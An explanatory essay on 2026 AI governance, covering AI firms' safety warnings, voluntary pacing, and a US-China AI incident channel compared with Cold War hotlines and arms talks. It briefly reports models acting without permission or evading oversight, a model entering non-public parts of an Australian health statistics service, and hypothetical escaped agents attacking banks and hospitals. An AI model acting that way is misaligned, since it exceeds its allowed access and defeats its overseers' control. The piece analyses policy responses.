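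Liability works well when a company can pay for the damage, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Criminal charges would frighten executives even if the damages exceeded the company's assets, though prosecutors would have to show what each executive knew or neglected.

The 22 countries could act most easily on the demand for exclusion from markets, since they would not need American consent. A small country that refused a popular model by itself would mostly hurt itself. If many countries acted together, a developer would have to weigh the lost sales against the cost of complying. Even then, exclusion would not stop a company from training a model for its own use.

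### Are the warnings self-serving?

Critics suspect that the chiefs' warnings are advertising, because a product that might threaten humanity must be powerful. They also suspect that the companies want rules that only established companies can afford to follow.

There is some evidence for the first. Quartz described an essay Amodei wrote in January 2026 as partly a positioning statement, in which the head of a leading company presented himself as the person who understood the danger. In New York, after warning about the risks to humanity, he told ministers that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing them. A government looking for a supplier could easily take this as a recommendation.

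But advertising does not explain the fall in share prices. On 14 September, the day after Altman's post, shares in SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor, fell 13% in Tokyo, and Samsung and SK Hynix each lost more than 4%. These figures come from a Chinese report on Bloomberg's coverage, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026). Altman also confirmed that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, in order to put safety first. He may have had other reasons for the delay, but a company trying to impress investors would hardly have chosen this message.

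OpenAI also disclosed failures that made it look careless. On 16 September it reported six more incidents in which models had behaved unexpectedly, for example by acting without permission or evading oversight. Outsiders had investigated the Hugging Face incident, so people can believe it happened without trusting Altman. His motives matter more in judging his forecasts and the laws he recommends.

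This evidence does not remove the suspicion about newcomers, because a company can be sincerely afraid and still prefer rules that protect its lead. A temporary fall in share prices might even be worthwhile for firms that would face less competition later. Willison noted that Anthropic was absent from an earlier letter on models with openly published weights. In its own statement, Anthropic denied having advocated a ban on such models, but it wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. A crackdown would certainly protect Anthropic's business, and it would also protect national security if the copied abilities were dangerous.

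Governments can reduce this problem by writing the rules themselves. They can exempt small developers, as California did in its law on safety frameworks, and let independent testers, rather than established companies, decide which models are dangerous. Opponents of a slowdown have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use for training, and Meta would find it harder to catch up with Anthropic if everyone slowed down. Because both sides have commercial interests, governments can't use self-interest alone to decide between their arguments.

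### Private talks and public consent

Few people had any say in the Dumfries House Principles. The King and the foundation's staff are unelected, and the participants negotiated in confidence, so outsiders cannot know which proposals the companies rejected. Asilomar had a similar weakness, though it admitted 21 journalists. The text is about the future of humanity, but all six companies the Ditchley Foundation named are American or American-owned.

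The best defence of how the principles came about is that they claim no legal authority. A charity may invite companies to write down their values, just as a newspaper may publish an editorial. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI thought that royal glamour, and Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China, helped the King bring people together. Privacy can also help rivals talk. Before the Bletchley summit, the Ditchley Foundation held a preparatory discussion that included Chinese participants. Confidentiality is more useful for such discussions than for drafting general principles, because Chinese and American researchers may be unable to speak frankly in public.

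Public consent would matter more if Britain used the principles as a basis for its G20 agreement, because governments would then be giving force to a text the companies had worked on in private. Governments could seek that consent by publishing the draft and inviting objections from people who were left out, including the trade unions that had no place at Bletchley. Altman himself told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

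The open meeting had the opposite weakness, because the speakers mostly repeated positions they already held. Ministers with an audience at home had little reason to concede anything. But everyone could see who disagreed, and journalists can now quote the company chiefs' promises back to them.

### Limits the companies could set for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the week after their first calls for a slower pace, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The releases show that a company can put out new models while saying that it is pacing itself, but they do not prove that either company broke its word. The models might have been safe, and neither chief executive had promised to stop.

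The July signatories cited competition, the usual excuse for not acting alone. Altman weakened that argument in New York when he said he did not believe OpenAI was locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down. He said it had slowed down alone before and would do so again. OpenAI's delay of its Astra model in August supports his claim. Amodei similarly promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe. If both men are right about their own companies, the companies need less outside help to slow down than the petition suggested.

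The two companies still need it for two reasons. One company cannot make Meta or a Chinese developer slow down, and a careful developer gains little safety if a careless one releases an equally dangerous model. Antitrust law also makes it risky for the two companies to agree on a joint pace themselves. Amodei was right to tell the Council that the risks were "bigger than any one company". But this argument excuses a company only from steps that would be useless or ruinous unless its rivals also took them. A company still has no excuse for failing to protect its own test environments, report incidents or admit evaluators, because these steps make it safer whatever others do.

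Anthropic has done somewhat more than ask. In November Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work there, and proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He said the company had taken its first voluntary steps towards these and hoped to formalise them. Outsiders would learn the most from a speed limit if the company stated it as a number. Until then, OpenAI and Anthropic could each publish how many weeks their safety work had delayed a model, and let the evaluators confirm the figure.

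## Trump and Xi in Washington, and the Cold War summits as precedent

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September 2026, just after the Security Council briefing, and agreed to set up a line on which each government could warn the other of a serious AI incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people compared the line to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. American and Soviet leaders got their crisis line without a summit, and later got a treaty that destroyed a whole class of nuclear missiles, but only after a summit that seemed to have failed.

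### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev could not exchange messages fast enough to keep up with events. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which suggested a way out, took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Before Kennedy had answered it, Moscow broadcast a second message with tougher terms. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave his telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle, and could only hope he would ride straight back to the office. Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles, because the usual diplomatic route was too slow.

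Diplomats in Geneva signed an agreement on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and the line opened on 30 August. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not meet to arrange it. Their only summit, in Vienna in 1961, had gone badly, and the Cuban missile crisis had since shown both men why they needed the line.

The hotline connected teleprinters, not telephones, in the Pentagon and Moscow by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Text suited a crisis better than speech because an interpreter under pressure might mistranslate a remark, and a leader who reads a message has time to think before replying. Each side wrote in its own language. The sender encrypted each message by combining it with a tape of random characters, and never reused the tape. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered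 copies through its embassy, so neither had to reveal how its other codes worked. Operators tested the line every hour.

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and Johnson told Kosygin that American planes were flying towards it only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. Nixon used the line during later wars in South Asia and the Middle East. In 1979 Carter used it to protest at the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the invasion continued. Such a line can correct a mistake about what the other side is doing, but it doesn't give either side a reason to change its own actions.

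### Geneva and Reykjavik

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985, six years after the previous US-Soviet summit. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also supported, in principle, a 50% cut in nuclear arms and a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, which could reach targets across Europe but not across an ocean. They did not limit any weapons at the summit, but they agreed to meet again.

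Gorbachev then proposed a quick meeting in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. The governments announced it less than two weeks beforehand. Teams under the American negotiator Paul Nitze and the Soviet marshal Sergei Akhromeyev worked through the first night and agreed to limit each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The leaders also agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and keep only 100 warheads each elsewhere. On the last afternoon, Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied that they could do it.

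They failed over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space. Gorbachev feared that a country with such a shield could attack without fear of retaliation, and he insisted that the research stay inside laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the whole deal collapsed because Gorbachev had offered it as a single package.

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate intermediate-range missiles separately from the rest of the package, and in July he gave up the 100 warheads in Soviet Asia. He and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington that December. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah, to check what left the factories.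 The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

### Did the meetings matter?

A sceptic could explain this outcome almost without mentioning the summits. Reagan had already proposed abolishing the missiles in 1981. From 1983 NATO deployed its own in western Europe, some of which could reach Soviet territory in minutes, which gave Moscow a good reason to want both sides' missiles gone. The Soviet economy was struggling to pay for the arms race, and professional negotiators had been working on the details, with interruptions, for five years. Gorbachev made the decisive concession at home, four months after Reykjavik and two weeks after the physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, had publicly argued for the same change.

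The lack of preparation at Reykjavik also had drawbacks. Margaret Thatcher and other allies were alarmed to learn that Reagan, without consulting them, had nearly bargained away the weapons that protected them.

The sceptic is mostly right about why a treaty became possible. Gorbachev had a reason to make concessions, which Stalin had lacked in 1946. But the Reykjavik meeting affected what the treaties contained and probably how soon they came. Each leader found out what the other would give up, and Gorbachev made offers that no Soviet negotiator had the authority to make. The figures from the first night reappeared in the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. The leaders could move so fast because Nitze's and Akhromeyev's teams knew the subject well enough to turn a conversation into numbers overnight. American and Chinese officials have had far less practice at negotiating about AI.

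### How Washington and Beijing began to talk about AI

President Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI risk. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued separate accounts of the meeting and did not hold a second round under Biden.

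Presidents Biden and Xi achieved slightly more themselves. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the affirmation. The commitment was probably easy to make, since neither government had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and they agreed on no way to verify compliance.

Trump and Xi revived the subject in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in both countries with its hacking abilities. They agreed to new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the governments had announced few details.

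The talks then became part of trade diplomacy. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc reported that the discussion left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this round the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to a Chinese broadcaster's report in 华尔街见闻's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

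Five days later the presidents had a deal. The state visit probably hurried Beijing's answer, which is some evidence that deadlines work. But the AI agreement was brief. ChinaTechNews reported that the results of the visit also included Chinese purchases of American coal, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and two pandas for an American zoo.

### The American and Chinese texts

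Each government published its own version, and ChinaTechNews quoted the passage on AI from both. The two passages are nearly the same, describing a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue, while the State Council wrote that they agreed to establish it. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council expected it "in" November.

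According to the White House, both sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", although the Chinese text does not use the term. The choice of term is unimportant for most purposes, but it could matter if the two governments ever had to decide whether an agreement on "SI incidents" covered an accident with an ordinary chatbot.

A bigger disagreement is over whether the dialogue should lead to global rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Asked the same day whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese spokesman supported talking to the Americans but wanted the UN to remain the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental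 dialogue* (2026)). Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further in October, calling for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

### Did the November exchange happen?

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, said Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

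The signs from the Chinese side were weaker. He Lifeng and Bessent, who had led the September dialogue, held a video call on 6 November. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) mentions trade consultations and American trade restrictions but not AI. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange.

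Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump listed super intelligence among subjects for cooperation, along with farm products and energy (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules the same day. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese account described no specific safety mechanism.

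Bessent announced a more definite result the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that super intelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Bessent did not define a major action, and an officer who spends ten seconds approving a computer-generated list of targets is "involved" in the decision. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the pledge. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how it would work.

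The presidents talked about AI in the promised month, but their governments' accounts describe no separate session of the dialogue or exchange of testing methods. The two governments may regard the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange. If so, its main product was an oral pledge that Bessent described on television.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue | Exchange of views, with no move towards global governance | Exchange of views, with the UN as the main channel for governance |
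| Testing models before release | Bessent expected the two sides to share methods | Not among the stated subjects |
| Military AI, after Shenzhen | Humans must take part in major military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

### Who would pick up, and for what

The channel's usefulness depends on what should trigger a warning, who will staff the line and what should follow an alert, but the two governments have not said any of this publicly. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

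Triggers are hard to define because AI incidents vary widely. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had looked at patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, it is unclear whether Washington should have called Beijing. A low threshold would lead to frequent calls about minor faults, while a high one would leave a government to discover an intrusion on its own and guess who was behind it.

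The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with the hotline and addressed it eight years later, in an agreement of September 1971. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems and to announce some missile tests in advance. If a nuclear weapon was involved in an accident, the country that owned it had to try to make it harmless.

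Officials could adapt much of this to AI. Each government could promise to report any AI system that had escaped its developer's control and might reach the other country's networks, and to do its best to shut the system down. It could also report an AI attack of unknown origin. A company would usually notice an escape before its government did, so the line would work only if developers had to report such incidents quickly to their own governments.

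Staffing matters because a hotline needs someone willing to answer it. China and the United States have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a defence hotline since 2008. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases Beijing had reasons to stay silent while it decided what to say. Trade officials, who have led the AI talks so far, are poorly placed to change this habit. More promisingly, the presidents also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications.

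### The guests at dinner

The published accounts of the negotiations name only officials, and nothing shows that the company chiefs at the state dinner took part in the talks. They may have had some influence beforehand. ABC News thought that the companies' warnings had helped create the conditions for the summit. It noted that OpenAI had called the week before for secure channels that governments and operators of critical infrastructure could use to share information about threats.

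The chiefs' absence from the negotiations mattered little while the governments were agreeing only that a channel should exist. Missile manufacturers did not take part in the Reykjavik talks either, but Reagan and Gorbachev controlled the missiles, whereas neither Trump nor Bessent runs the systems most likely to cause an AI incident. Engineers from the companies will have to help decide what an alert should contain, such as the network addresses an escaped model is using, and who in each company has the authority to switch the model off.

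### Can rivals cooperate?

Both governments say they want to win. Trump has said that "whoever wins with AI wins". Bessent, even while announcing the military pledge, argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that it was "very difficult to take aggressive action together" because they valued AI for competition.

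The usual reply is that an escaped model or an engineered virus would hurt both countries. This argument is strongest for terrorism, because neither government gains on the other when a terrorist group gets a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the same basis in the 1960s, when they wrote a treaty to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing could warn each other about a group trying to make a pathogen with AI, and neither would give up any advantage over the other.

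Accidents are more complicated because an uncontrollable AI takeover would harm both countries, but many smaller accidents would hurt only one. If agents from an American company broke into Chinese hospitals, China would suffer the damage, and America's interest would be in avoiding retaliation. The appeal to shared harm also depends on how strongly leaders believe in that harm. Reagan and Gorbachev both feared nuclear war, but Trump has often dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity.

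The reply fails when applied to the pace of development, because each side fears the other's success as well as its accidents. China would not want a slowdown that left the United States ahead, and Washington would not accept one that let China catch up. If each expects to gain enough from racing, promises will not help, as in the earlier game with racing payoffs.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed these curbs among the threats to the thaw between the two countries. In theory, a president could offer to relax them in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, the kind of trade between subjects that leaders can make and ministries cannot. But the United States had kept chips out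 of the September talks on alerts. The offer may also be worth less than it was. Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy, while it built up its own chip industry.

Rivalry therefore limits what these talks are likely to achieve, but it is a poor reason not to hold them. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue lets Washington see what China is doing with AI and understand its vulnerabilities, Chow reported. Chinese officials can presumably learn about American plans in the same way. This gives both governments a selfish reason to keep meeting, but also a reason to reveal as little as possible. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that is not sensitive.

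### From a warning to a limit

When two governments distrust each other, a warning is most useful if the recipient can check it. Suppose AI agents escape from an American developer and start attacking Chinese banks. Beijing sees an attack from American servers and may suspect the US government. An American official could send the servers' addresses and a description of how the agents break in, which Chinese engineers could compare with their own records within minutes. The official could also say when the company would shut the servers down. If the attack then stopped on time, Beijing would find it easier to believe that it was an accident.

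A warning might still be false, since a government could attack deliberately and blame runaway AI, and no phone line can rule that out. The sender also has to admit a failure and perhaps reveal what its best models can do. But a government can decide each time whether sending a warning is in its interest, and it loses little if the other side has lied about something else.

A limit on development is different, because a government that keeps to it may fall behind if its rival cheats. The two countries would first have to agree on what to limit, such as the computing power used in training or the extent to which AI may build its successors. They would also need to know where the large data centres are and be able to inspect them. The 1987 treaty made verification fairly easy by banning a whole class of missile, so finding even one proved a violation. Finding AI chips would not prove a violation,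 because the same chips can train permitted and forbidden models.

Both governments would then have to bind their companies. Trump would need Congress to pass a law, which he has shown no wish to request, and Xi would have to restrain firms that China is counting on to catch up. Each government would also want an agreed response to cheating, which could be as modest as the right to resume its own development.

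None of this is on the agenda for mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. They have tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce to settle. They could still take a few minutes to name the office at each end of the incident channel and tell officials to test it every day.
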